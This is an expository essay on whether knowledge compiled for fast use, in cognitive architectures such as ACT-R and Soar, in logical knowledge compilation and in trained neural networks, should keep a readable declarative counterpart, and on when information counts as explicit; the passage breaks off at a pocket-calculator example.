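# Must compiled knowledge keep a declarative form? Inspection, meta-reasoning and self-modification in learned systems

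## The question and the distinction behind it

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long distinguished between knowledge that a system stores as statements, which it reads and reasons from, and knowledge that it stores as procedures, which it runs. Practice turns statements into procedures, and training can produce a procedure with no statements behind it. Either way, the resulting procedure is usually fast and hard to read. When a system has learned something it can use but not state, should there also be a version that a person or the system itself can read?

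A learner driver is taught the steps for changing gear: press the clutch, move the lever, let the clutch up while pressing the accelerator. For some weeks she goes through them one at a time, and her gear changes are slow. A year later she changes gear in the middle of a conversation without consulting the steps, and she may have trouble listing them if a friend asks. Should she have kept the list? She no longer uses it when she drives, but it would help if she had to teach somebody else or wanted to find out why she had begun to grind the gears.

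### Statements and procedures

Knowledge in *declarative form* is encoded as statements that many different processes can read, combine and revise. Knowledge in *procedural form* is encoded as something a system can use only by running it. The psychologists Dienes and Perner gave an example of each in 1999, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012). A program can store the general declaration that every human individual is mortal, and consult it whenever a new individual enters the database. Or it can contain a specialised procedure that records each human individual as mortal when that individual enters the database.

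When a user enters Socrates as a human, both programs record that he is mortal. If the user then enters Zeus as an immortal, only the program with the declaration and the ordinary rules of logic can conclude that Zeus is not human. The other program's specialised procedure runs only when someone enters a human, and no other part of that program can use what the procedure contains.

Programmers know a related contrast between interpreting and compiling. An *interpreter* carries out a program's text as it reads it, so it rereads the line `area = side * side` every time the program needs an area. A *compiler* translates the text beforehand into instructions for the processor, and the machine then multiplies without looking at the line. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, traced a long separation between AI and the rest of computing to this choice.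 From the mid-1950s most programmers switched to compilers for speed, while AI researchers stayed with interpreted languages because they thought an intelligent program would need the flexibility.

The two contrasts are different. The line about the area is already a command, and in that sense procedural, before it is compiled. But while the text exists, an editor, a compiler or a colleague can read it, whereas the processor's instructions are of little use to anything but the processor. *Compiled knowledge*, in the broad sense used here, is knowledge held in a form built for fast use, whether some process converted it from statements or training produced it directly from data. Examples include the multiply instruction and the numerical weights a trained spam filter uses to score a message.

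Two more terms describe what people and programs do with knowledge besides using it, and a small program illustrates both. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) showed part of a program that prints the heading of a day's schedule. It takes the date as a six-digit number, splits the number by division, and calls a calendar function to find the day of the week. The code includes a comment beside the call, for human readers, that the calendar function is invalid after 2001. A maintainer who reads the comment learns of the limit without having to see the program print a wrong weekday. This is an example of *inspection*, in which a person, another program or the system itself examines what a system knows without relying only on its behaviour.

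Now suppose the program could also read the limit and, when given a date in 2005, looked for another way to find the weekday. That would be *meta-reasoning*, which is reasoning about the system's own knowledge or reasoning. The program as written cannot do this because the machine skips comments. According to Bobrow's *Dimensions of Representation* (1975), one question a designer should ask of any scheme for storing knowledge is how much the system explicitly holds about its own structure and operation.

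### The controversy of the 1970s

In the late 1960s the declarative form seemed to be winning. It was implemented in theorem provers, programs that store many logical statements and derive new ones by general rules of inference. Winograd credited this approach with modularity and generality. Each fact is valid whatever else is in the store, so a person can add one without working out how it connects with the others. One fact can also help answer many questions. For example, from "every dog has an owner" and "Fido is a dog", a theorem prover can infer that somebody owns Fido, even if nobody recorded who. Goldstein and Papert wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* at MIT, where many opponents of the declarative form worked, but they also granted that general statements take less memory and are easier to update.

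But using them took too much computing time. A theorem prover of the time tried whatever statements fitted the rules of logic, with no way to pick out those likely to be relevant. According to Winograd, doubling the number of facts squared the running time, and existing systems held fewer than a hundred facts, often fewer than ten. Newell blamed the uniformity of the method, which gave a programmer no way to tell the theorem prover how to approach a problem.

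A children's story that Goldstein and Papert took from the work of Eugene Charniak shows the difficulty. Janet means to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny objects that Jack already has a top, and adds, "He will make you take it back." Two general statements about shops are enough, in principle, to work out which top "it" refers to. A shop will exchange goods in good condition, and a new, unused thing is in good condition. But the program first has to recognise that the sentence calls for knowledge about shops, when a simple rule of grammar would have supplied the wrong answer. It then has to pick these two statements out of a very large stock that includes many similar ones.

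The procedural side proposed to put knowledge into the procedures that apply it. In a world of toy blocks, the knowledge of how to put one block on another becomes a short routine that clears the top of the lower block, grasps the other block, moves it there and lets go. The program spends no time selecting the next fact to try, because the programmer has already made that choice. Procedures are also a natural way to write such knowledge down. In his 1975 chapter *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*, as excerpted in *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction*, Winograd held that much of what we know is hard to describe in a purely declarative way, and gave building stacks as an example. He thought heuristic knowledge (rules of thumb about what to try) was especially awkward to state apart from the reasoning process that uses it, and easy to build into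 a procedure.

Knowledge written as procedures was hard to change. Winograd observed in his lectures that altering one subroutine can have far-reaching effects on every other subroutine that calls it, and that a program can do only what its author explicitly planned. His schedule-printing program also illustrates this. A human assistant told always to centre headings and print them in red would simply do so, but a program written to produce one particular schedule may have no single place to make that change.

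Flexibility and speed did not divide neatly between the two forms. Winograd had written the grammar of SHRDLU, his program that conversed in English about toy blocks, as procedures, and he defended that choice partly on grounds of flexibility. The rule for "and" was, roughly, to look for another phrase like the one just found, and because it was a procedure he could keep refining it. Nor was either form always easier to write. "All dogs are animals" is quicker to state than to turn into a program that uses it effectively, while stacking blocks is easier to write as a procedure. Readability was also in dispute. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, compared the language programs of the day, and one of his main points of comparison was the relative clarity of procedural and static representations.

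Newell later judged the arguments largely inconclusive, because any computation needs both forms. Statements have no effect until a procedure reads them, and a procedure needs something to work on. He warned that he was a partisan in parts of this history, but this point is hard to dispute. He also called the episode the closest the young field had come to a public controversy, and thought its practical effect was enormous. Little work on theorem proving continued, and a family of new programming languages appeared.

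One of these languages, Planner, was already a compromise between logic and ordinary programming. Its rules can be close to logical statements, such as a rule for showing that one block is on another by finding a third block between them, or close to ordinary programs, such as the stacking routine above. Planner finds rules for a goal by matching a pattern, so the programmer doesn't have to name them. If the programmer recommends which rule to use, Planner runs like any other programming language. Otherwise, it falls back on a general search.

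Winograd's own attempt to combine the two forms went further. He was working on it with Bobrow at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto while Minsky, at MIT, was calling for larger units of knowledge that joined facts and procedures more closely (*A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, 1974). Both used frames, which are collections of facts and procedures about one concept. In Winograd's example, the frame for "pay" describes paying as a kind of giving in which the object is money and the reason is a debt. A general mechanism can decide whether an act was a payment by checking it against each of these entries. The frame may also contain a special procedure that decides quickly, and this takes precedence over the general mechanism.

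This is an early description of compiled knowledge that keeps its readable version. Winograd wanted this redundancy so that if one method failed, the system could turn to another, perhaps slower and more general. He acknowledged that he had not worked the system out in detail, so the frame design is evidence of what seemed desirable in 1974, not of what worked. The example also includes no way to update the quick procedure when the entries change. If somebody revises the entries for "pay" so that settling a debt in goods counts as payment, the procedure still applies the old test, and since it takes precedence, the revision has no effect until somebody rewrites the procedure too.

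### Keeping a statement and making one

All these people were arguing about how programmers should write down knowledge they already had, more or less, in words. The driver also had the steps in words, from her instructor, before she could change gear. In cases like these the statements existed before they were converted, so it makes sense to ask whether to keep them. Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr argued in 1979 for keeping them, which takes some storage and the work of checking that the statements still match what the system does.

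The word "keep" is misleading when training produced the ability directly, because there was never a declarative form to keep. For example, engineers can train a spam filter by showing it many messages, each marked as spam or not, and adjusting its weights after every mistake. No one writes a rule about what makes a message suspicious at any stage. Anyone who wants a *declarative counterpart* (a declarative form that states what a piece of compiled knowledge does or contains) has to make one.

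One of Bobrow's examples shows the difference, though it involves no learning. He represented the same picture, a black square standing on one corner, in several ways. One was a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the picture was dark. Another was a short description that gave the size as 4, the colour as black and the orientation as 45 degrees. Someone who has the description can read the size directly, and need only worry that the picture has changed since the description was written. The grid contains the size only implicitly, so someone who has only the grid must count the ones along an edge and might miscount. Counting is easy here because we know what a one stands for and what an edge looks like, but we aren't given the equivalent information about the weights of a trained network.

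The question of whether a procedure can always be put as a statement is close to a long-running dispute in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the customary distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something, such as playing the piano. Rapaport's *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001) lists Gilbert Ryle's essay on knowing how and knowing that first, followed by Winograd's chapter. The philosopher Jason Stanley has since argued that the AI distinction concerns only different ways of deriving the same factual knowledge. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* objects mainly that a procedure may produce an action, such as an arm movement, rather than anything true or false. That seems right, but an observer can still describe the movement in statements. The objection therefore shows only that the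 system itself need not consult a declarative counterpart to the procedure, not that no counterpart exists.

This has become a practical matter for systems built by training. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, gets most of its abilities from data. Its builders wrote the training program, not the knowledge. If they want to check what the model has learned, correct one part of it, or let the model modify itself, they have no original statements to go back to. They first have to produce any statements they use, and then find some reason to believe them.

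## How compilation works and what it discards

Some programs convert readable statements into a faster form by a known procedure, so we can compare each statement with its compiled version and see what was discarded. Two of the best examples are ACT-R and Soar. These are *cognitive architectures*, general designs for a mind with fixed memory systems and fixed ways of learning, to which researchers add knowledge about particular tasks. Logicians have a separate method for compiling formulas, which makes no claim about minds.

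### Merging rules in ACT and ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson used ACT, the ancestor of ACT-R, to explain what practice does to a skill. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981), he followed a student who had just read the geometry postulate that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student repeated the wording aloud, matched one side and then another to the diagram, lost track, and went back to check what the postulate required. Four problems later, the student named the postulate for a new diagram "right off the top of my head".

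ACT stores facts in a declarative memory and if-then rules, called *productions*, in a procedural one. When a production's condition matches the current situation, it *fires* and its action runs. At first the student has the postulate only as a set of facts, and very general productions work out how to apply them. With practice, *composition* merges productions that fired one after another, and *proceduralization* writes the facts they used into the productions.

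Anderson illustrated composition and proceduralization with a telephone number. One production dials the first digit, and another dials whichever digit follows the one just dialled. Composition merges them into a production that dials the first two digits. In general, when "if A then B" fires and then "if C then D" fires, the merged production's condition is A plus any part of C that B did not supply, and its action is B and D. The caller still has to hold the number in mind. Proceduralization removes that need by putting the digits into the production, which becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3". After enough rounds of both processes, a single production dials the whole of 432-2815. Anderson said he knew some telephone numbers this way, as something to dial and not as a fact.

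According to Taatgen's *Learning Rules and Productions* (2002), ACT\*, an early version of the theory, could produce too many invalid rules and too many that were of little use. In *Skill Acquisition*, Taatgen recalls developing the present mechanism, *production compilation*, during a sabbatical in 1999, when ACT-R had no plausible way to learn new rules. Production compilation combines composition and proceduralization, but allows each rule at most one request to declarative memory.

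Because of that restriction, ACT-R needs three rules to add three numbers:

1. If the goal is to add three numbers, request the sum of the first two.
2. If that sum has arrived, request the sum of it and the third number.
3. If the second sum has arrived, give it as the answer.

To add 1, 2 and 3, ACT-R retrieves the fact that 1 + 2 = 3, then the fact that 3 + 3 = 6, and answers 6. Production compilation then merges the first two rules. The new rule omits the request for 1 + 2 and the test for whether the answer has arrived, and includes the retrieved 3: "if the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, request the sum of 3 and the third number". Merging this rule with the last of the original three removes the remaining retrieval and produces the rule "if the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6".

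The original rules add any three numbers whose sums are in memory, while the compiled rule works for only one set of three. Taatgen considers this realistic, since most people know the sum of 1, 2 and 3 immediately but have to work out the sum of 9, 3 and 4. ACT\* could have merged the steps into one rule that adds any three numbers at once, which people generally cannot do however much they practise.

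A compiled rule can still apply widely if the rules it came from were very general. Taatgen's *Production Compilation* describes a model of children learning the English past tense. When the model searches for the past tense of "walk", it happens to retrieve "work, worked" instead, finds the pattern in this example and applies it to "walk". Compiling the general strategy of analogy together with the example produces the rule "copy the stem and add -ed", which does not contain the word "work" and applies to every verb.

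Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, reported a similar case in which the example disappears, with measurements of real learners. Students of the programming language LISP had to define a function that returns the first element of a list, and most copied the pattern of a worked example that converts temperatures. A simulation of one learner compiled two rules from the exercise, and neither refers to the worked example. The students then defined a function that returns the second element. The median time to type the opening pattern fell from 237 seconds to 96, and the median number of errors fell from 2 to none. On the hardest step, naming the function's input, median errors fell from 3 to none. Compilation predicts this improvement, but a student who remembered the first solution and copied that instead of the temperature example would also have improved.

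### Chunking in Soar

In Soar, learning starts when the system gets stuck, which Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, calls an *impasse*. This happens when Soar's rules propose no action, propose several without determining which to take, or select one that the system lacks the knowledge to carry out. Soar then opens a *substate*, a separate workspace with access to the original situation. There it can plan, search its memory for facts, or simulate the result of each action.

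Taatgen gives an example with toy blocks. Blocks A and C have clear tops, C is on the table, and the goal is to put C on A. Soar's rules propose moving A onto C and moving C onto A, and nothing favours either move. In the substate, Soar simulates both moves and finds that moving C onto A reaches the goal immediately. It passes back a preference for that move, which resolves the impasse.

When a substate produces a result like this preference, Soar traces back through the reasoning that led to it. It starts with the rule that created the preference and looks at what that rule tested. Any tested item that belongs to the original situation, such as C being on the table, becomes a condition of a new rule. If an item existed only in the substate, such as the imagined tower after the move, Soar finds the rule that created it and looks at what that rule tested. The trace ends when every branch has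 reached the original situation. Laird calls this process *chunking*.

The new rule applies when two blocks are clear, the first is on the table, and the goal has the first on top of the second. It makes Soar prefer moving the first onto the second. The next time these conditions hold, for any two blocks, Soar chooses at once without an impasse. If the blocks had colours, the rule would leave them out unless the reasoning had depended on them. It also leaves out the other move that Soar considered.

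Laird reports that the latest version of chunking ensures that learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, and as general as that reasoning allows. This guarantee covers only the conversion of reasoning into rules, so if the agent is wrong about how blocks behave, the rule will be wrong in the same way. Soar avoids chunking decisions based on numerical preferences, because the same reasoning might lead to a different decision next time.

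Production compilation in ACT-R can happen whenever two rules fire in sequence, but it combines only two rules at a time, so a long procedure gets shorter only over many repetitions. Chunking in Soar happens only when a substate produces a result, but it can condense any number of rule firings into one rule. The systems also differ in how soon they use what they learn, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022). ACT-R chooses between competing rules partly by a number called *utility*. A new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time the system learns the same rule again, so ACT-R uses it in place of the original pair only after enough repetitions. Soar can use a new rule straight away. To make Soar match human learning closely, Laird and his colleagues had to change it so that it also needed to learn a rule several times before using it.

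Neither system compiles away a step that involves an exchange with the outside world. A robot that has to look at a door to find out whether it is open will still have to do so no matter how much it practices.

*Explanation-based learning*, a machine learning method from the 1980s, generalises a proof in much the same way. In Taatgen's example, a conference accepts a paper if at least one reviewer rates it good and none rates it poor. Reviewers a and b both rate a paper good. The program proves from the general rules that the conference should accept it, then turns the proof into a shortcut that accepts any paper that b rates good and a doesn't rate poor. The shortcut also handles a paper that a rates fair and b rates good, but not one that a rates good and b rates fair. The conference would accept that paper too, so for such papers the program has to go back to the general rules.

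The general rules already imply everything in the shortcut. The shortcut's only benefit is speed, and even that is uncertain, because checking whether each extra rule applies takes time. A rule that is true but rarely useful can therefore slow the system down, which researchers call the utility problem. Taatgen complained in 2002 that Soar could not remove learned rules that slowed it down, but the version Laird describes can delete learned rules that it rarely uses.

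### Compiling a formula

Slow reasoning held back theorem provers. *Knowledge compilation* in logic addresses this by doing most of the work before anyone asks a question. A program first converts a formula into an equivalent one, which may take a long time, and then uses the new formula to answer many questions quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms that the new formula can take.

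Suppose a town has two rules for its buildings. Every building must have an electric water pump or a diesel one (or both), and any building with an electric pump must have a generator. If A stands for having an electric pump, B for a diesel pump and C for a generator, the rules together are:

(A or B) and (not A or C)

A building either has or lacks each of the three things, so there are eight possible combinations. Logicians call each combination that the rules permit a *model* of the formula.

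We can't count the models of each rule separately and multiply the results, because both rules mention electric pumps and so are not independent. The pump rule permits three of the four combinations of A and B, and the generator rule permits three of the four combinations of A and C. Multiplying these gives nine, but only eight combinations of A, B and C exist. We could instead test all eight, but each further feature doubles the number of tests, and 30 features would require more than a billion.

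A compiler can rewrite the rules by splitting on whether the building has an electric pump:

(A and C) or (not A and B)

In words, a permitted building has either an electric pump and a generator, or no electric pump and a diesel one. This formula is true in exactly the same cases as the original, but it has two properties the original lacks. The parts joined by each "and" share no variables, which Darwiche and Marquis call *decomposability*. The two sides of the "or" can never both be true, a property they call *determinism*, because one side requires an electric pump and the other rules it out.

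Counting is easier when both sides mention all three variables, a property called *smoothness*. The left side doesn't mention diesel pumps, so we add "B or not B" to it, and we add "C or not C" to the right side. These additions don't change what the formula means. Because the formula is decomposable, we can multiply the number of choices across each "and". The left side has one choice for A, two for B and one for C, which makes 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 models. The right side has one choice for A, one for B and two for C, which also makes 2. Because the formula is deterministic, no combination appears on both sides, so the rules permit 2 + 2 = 4 of the eight combinations.

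The same procedure works on a compiled formula of any size. A program goes through the formula once, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". Counting therefore takes *polynomial time*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the compiled formula's length. No one knows a polynomial-time method for counting the models of formulas in their original form.

The compiled formula may be enormous. Each property that makes more questions easy also tends to make some formulas longer. The most extreme form is a plain list of all the models, which is very easy to search but may have billions of entries. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no compiler can turn every formula into a reasonably short form that lets us quickly check even something as basic as whether a given "or" statement follows from it. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic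 Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that programs that search for an answer without compiling first can be faster in practice.

A compiled formula can also be harder to extend. Suppose the town adds a rule that no building may have both a diesel pump and a generator. In the original form, we write the new rule after the other two. If we attach it to the compiled form with an "and", both sides mention diesel pumps and generators, so the formula is no longer decomposable. Multiplying their model counts would give 4 × 3 = 12 models, when the right answer is 2. A compiler has to work the new rule into the formula, and Darwiche and Marquis showed that for formulas that are only decomposable and deterministic, no efficient general way to do this exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A stricter form, in which the formula always splits on the variables in the same fixed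 order, lets a program join two compiled formulas efficiently, but it can be much longer.

### What is missing afterwards

A compiled rule usually does not include its justification. The ACT-R rule that answers 6 contains neither of the addition facts behind it. If the system had believed that 1 + 2 = 4 when it compiled the rule, the rule would answer 7, and correcting the fact later would not change the rule. Anderson's example is a child who hears that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. As long as she stores this as a fact, she can notice that it is false and disregard it. If it became a production, it would mark every goal as achieved as soon as she had it, and she would never try to do anything.

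Soar's rule for the blocks keeps the conditions that mattered but not the reason they make the move a good one. Even logical compilation, which preserves every consequence of the original, can lose this kind of information. For example, a building with a generator and no pump breaks one of the two town rules. The original formula shows which one, since "A or B" is false and "not A or C" is true. In the compiled formula, both sides are false and the two rules no longer appear separately, so it doesn't show which one was broken.

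Compilation also removes the intermediate steps, and with them the chance to stop and check. Anderson imagined a procedure that includes pulling a lever. While the system is still interpreting its instructions, it can consider whether pulling the lever would do any harm in the current situation. Once it has compiled the procedure, it pulls the lever as part of a single sequence, and many of the tests are gone. Anderson thought this was a good reason for people to compile gradually, because they can catch a missing test while they still partly monitor what they do. When an impasse ends, Soar deletes everything in the substate except the results, and according to Laird, its memory of past events doesn't record substates either. Training a language model to answer without writing out its reasoning removes comparable steps.

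Compiled knowledge often answers fewer questions than the original. ACT-R can retrieve the fact that 1 + 2 = 3 from any part of it, so a system that knows the 1 and the 3 can find the 2. The compiled addition rule runs only when the goal is to add those three numbers. A compiled formula can still answer every question the original could, though not always quickly, unless someone drops a variable. For example, if we no longer care about electric pumps, we can reduce the town's rules to "B or C", which means that every permitted building has a diesel pump or a generator. This keeps everything the rules imply about those two features, but we can't use it to find out whether a building with an electric pump needs a generator.

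Only the logical method guarantees that the compiled version is equivalent to all of the original knowledge. Explanation-based learning and chunking produce rules that follow from the original knowledge but cover only part of it. In ACT, adding a compiled rule can change what the system does even when every rule is sound. Anderson used this to explain *Einstellung*, an effect that the psychologist Luchins had found. People solved a series of geometry problems by proving that two triangles were congruent. Then they got a problem with a much shorter solution, because the two angles were opposite each other where two lines crossed. They still used congruent triangles, while people who had not done the series were much more likely to see the short proof.

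On Anderson's account, ACT at first applies the production for crossing lines because its condition is more specific than that of the general production that starts a proof by triangles. Composition then creates a triangle production with detailed conditions. Neither this production nor the one for crossing lines is more specific than the other, so ACT applies the stronger one, which is likely to be the one it has just practised. The resulting proof is valid but longer than the one ACT would have produced before composition.

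In ACT-R, production compilation adds a rule and deletes nothing, so the separate rules stay in procedural memory and the addition facts stay in declarative memory. Anderson had already used the idea that the original knowledge survives in ACT, to explain how people recognise letters from a short list they have memorised. They answer more slowly when the list is longer, but the difference shrinks as they practise with the same list. He proposed that practice creates a production for each letter, which runs alongside the original search through the list, and whichever finishes first gives the answer.

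In ACT-R, a fact can remain in memory but become impossible to retrieve. The system gives each fact an *activation* based on how recently and often it has used the fact, and it never retrieves facts with very low activation. If a compiled rule makes a fact unnecessary, the system may stop retrieving it, and its activation may eventually fall too low for retrieval. This could explain how someone comes to remember a telephone number only by dialling it.

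In Soar the original rules also survive, since a new rule replaces none of them. Soar no longer reaches the impasse that used to set off the longer reasoning, so the old rules are not used in that situation, but they are still available for situations that the new rule does not cover. Only the particular course of reasoning that produced the new rule is lost. Compiling a formula produces a separate formula, so whoever ran the compiler can keep the original or throw it away.

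Compiled knowledge can still be readable. The learned rules from ACT-R and Soar are easy to follow when a researcher puts them into English, even though Taatgen describes production rules as closed to conscious inspection by the mind that uses them. In the logical example, the town's compiled rules are as easy to read as the original ones, and they are still a statement that is true or false of any building. Darwiche and Marquis warn that the most powerful compiled forms are not suitable for people to write or interpret directly, and no one could follow a formula with millions of parts. But many different programs can still query it. For instance, to check whether every permitted building has a diesel pump or a generator, a program sets B and C to false and finds that both sides of the compiled formula are then false, so no permitted building lacks both.

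## What would count as a declarative counterpart

A declarative counterpart to compiled knowledge can be the original statements, if somebody kept them, equivalent statements that a program translated back from the compiled form, an observer's description that mostly matches what the system does, or the system's own answer when asked. We have different reasons to believe each of these, and each can be wrong in different ways.

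### Four kinds of counterpart

A *retained source* is the original statement from which the compiled form was made. If the town keeps its two rules about pumps and generators after compiling them, those rules are a retained source. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for neural networks. A user writes a decision tree, which is a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer, and a program converts it exactly into a network. Each question becomes two neurons, one for yes and one for no, and the network represents a path through the tree by joining the answers along it with "and".

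A correct conversion guarantees only that the tree and the network match when the conversion runs. Training the network on new examples later changes its weights but not the tree, and if somebody edits the tree without converting it again, the network still follows the old version. This is *drift*, the same fault that left Winograd's quick test for "pay" inconsistent with the revised entries. A retained source is therefore reliable only if its maintainers consistently keep it and the network matched.

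In an *exact translation*, a program derives statements from the compiled form, and a proof shows that the two are equivalent. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives such a method, with proofs, for several kinds of network. It relies on the fact that many common neurons behave in only two ways, outputting the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero if it isn't.

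Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two such neurons. The first adds up x + y − 1 and the second adds up x − y. The network's answer is the first neuron's output plus twice the second's. An equivalent tree asks whether x + y is more than 1, and then whether x is more than y:

- If both are true, the answer is (x + y − 1) + 2(x − y), or 3x − y − 1.
- If only the first is true, the answer is x + y − 1.
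- If only the second is true, the answer is 2x − 2y.
- If neither is true, the answer is 0.

The tree and the network give the same answer for every x and y. But each extra neuron can double the number of branches, so a network with 20 neurons could need about a million. The tree's questions also get harder to read, because each one can involve all the inputs. For a photograph, a question might be whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is above zero. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate how much each input affected the answer.

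Exact translations are usually hard to use because of their size, but this problem can sometimes be avoided. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) translated two networks of a restricted kind into compact logical diagrams. Both networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits from the same data, and both were very accurate. The researchers used the diagrams to calculate that one was much more robust than the other, meaning that it took more changes to an image to alter its answer.

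A proof shows that the translation method is correct, but the program that carries it out may still have bugs. Some forms make it possible to check for them. According to *The Language of Search* (2011), a program can test in polynomial time whether two fixed-order formulas are equivalent. Two teams could therefore translate the same network with separate software and compare the results without reading either translation.

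An *approximate description* agrees with the compiled form in only some cases, and the share in which it agrees is called its *fidelity*. One of many ways to produce such a description for a network is to train a small decision tree to imitate it. No proof links the description to the network, so the only evidence that they agree comes from testing. Suppose an analyst describes a spam filter as blocking any message that contains a link and comes from an unknown sender. On 10,000 test messages, her description matches the filter's decision 9,800 times, a fidelity of 98%. If 100 of those messages were invoices from new suppliers, the description could be wrong about all of them and still get that score.

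Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that she had found the right cause. If the filter reacts to attachments, and the messages with links in her sample were exactly those with attachments, her description would match every decision but give the wrong reason. A description is *faithful* if it names the causes that produced the output. A test of fidelity can't establish faithfulness, although a test on messages with links but no attachments would have exposed this mistake.

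A *self-report* is a counterpart that the system itself produces when asked. If the system looks up a stored rule and prints it, the report is as good as the stored rule. If there is no stored rule, the report may come from a process with no access to whatever produces the behaviour. The driver, asked how she changes gear, might repeat a list from her instructor that she stopped following years ago. A language model can produce an *invention*, a fluent explanation of its answer that it can write because it learned from many human explanations, whether or not this one is true of the model. Researchers have begun to test when models' self-reports are accurate, which requires something to compare the reports with, such as the model's behaviour.

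### When information is explicit

A counterpart must also be in declarative form. A program might read and combine the statements in a tree with a million branches, but a person couldn't. To decide whether such a tree counts as declarative, we need to know when information is explicit.

Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) distinguishes three ways in which a system can contain information. Information is *explicit* if the system contains a physical object that stands for it, such as a string of symbols, in the place where the system would use it, and has some mechanism for reading that object (definition quoted in Chandler 2000, *On Being Inexplicit*). Information is *implicit* if it follows logically from what is explicit. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never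 derived this (Spitzer 2016, *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*). Information is *tacit* if it is built into the way the system works, so that the system acts in accordance with it without consulting it.

Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the rival's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But the program contained no statement to that effect.

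Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes two ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. The program might consider its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and make the first acceptable move it finds. This should keep the queen at home. But if its test of a good move favours aggression, which suits the later parts of the game, the program will reach the queen too soon, because lower-valued pieces have few aggressive moves in the opening and it rejects the moves they do have. Alternatively, the program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this, and the program then has to bring out its queen to protect its knights.

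The designer's remark is an approximate description, equally accurate in both cases. It would help an opponent in either case, but it would be much less useful to a programmer who wanted to fix the fault. The programmer would have to change the test of a good move in one case and the tactics for the centre in the other, and neither is specifically about queens.

The second case also shows a limit of exact translation. The queen comes out only because of what opponents do, so we could translate the whole program into statements and still not find the remark among them or derive it from them. Cummins compares this to giving someone directions to his house by counting turns and naming a car parked opposite. The directions lead to one house, but nobody can work out where it is without following them or having a map. For some counterparts, then, we need facts about the system's surroundings as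 well as everything inside it.

Dennett's definition requires a mechanism for reading the symbols but doesn't limit how long the reading may take. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that explicitness depends on how much work it takes to get at the information. The phrase "the fifth root of 3125" gives the same number as the numeral 5, but less explicitly, because the reader has to calculate it. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. Explicitness also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can answer at once.

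On this view, the information in a sentence isn't always explicit. Kirsh's example is "Police police police police police", which is grammatical and means that police who are policed by other police also police police. Most people can't work out this meaning without help. Information can also be explicit without language, as when someone hears a noise and points to where it came from, which identifies the place better than most descriptions would.

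According to Chandler, Kirsh counted information as explicit only if it can be retrieved in constant time, meaning that the time needed doesn't grow with the size of the expression. This seems too strict, since a long English sentence takes longer to read than a short one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a position between the two. It keeps a requirement about structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. For counterparts, this is more useful than a fixed cutoff, because an auditor may have a month to study a system, while a program that checks its own next step may have a few milliseconds.

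Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure the degree. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader can use. The information about Y that such a reader can get from X is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the reader's uncertainty about Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains with it. In both cases we assume that the reader uses the best method in V.

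Suppose an enemy will attack at dawn or at dusk, and we think the two equally likely, so our uncertainty is 1 bit. We then intercept a message that gives the time. If it is in plain language, our uncertainty drops to 0, and we have gained 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If it is in a code we can't break, our uncertainty stays at 1 bit, and we have gained 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Standard information theory doesn't limit the reader's computing power, so it assigns the message 1 bit in both cases, provided the code is breakable in principle. It also implies that processing the message can't add information about the attack. But decoding the message makes it more useful to us, and the new measure reflects this by rising from 0 to 1 bit.

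The same reasoning explains how a description derived from a trained network can be useful. The weights already determine everything the description contains about the network, but a person may be able to use the description when they can't use the weights. The measure also depends on Y, the question the reader wants to answer, so an inspector who wants to know about invoices needs a counterpart that is explicit about invoices. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of how much structure a limited observer can extract from data, but that measure does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

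*DCI-ES* (2022) applies a similar idea to the numbers inside a trained network. Researchers pick a fact about the input, such as the colour of an object in a picture, and train a series of predictors, from very simple to powerful, to recover it from those numbers. If the simplest predictor does as well as the best, the fact is as explicit as it can be. If only a powerful predictor succeeds, the information is present but hard to extract.

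### An adding circuit, a table, bad code and a weight file

Dennett's example of tacit representation was a pocket calculator. As Spitzer explains, engineers designed the circuit to conform to the rules of arithmetic, but the circuit contains no statement of them. When someone enters 2 + 2, the calculator doesn't look up a rule that the answer is 4. A declarative counterpart exists in the engineers' specification or any arithmetic textbook, but the calculator can't use it.

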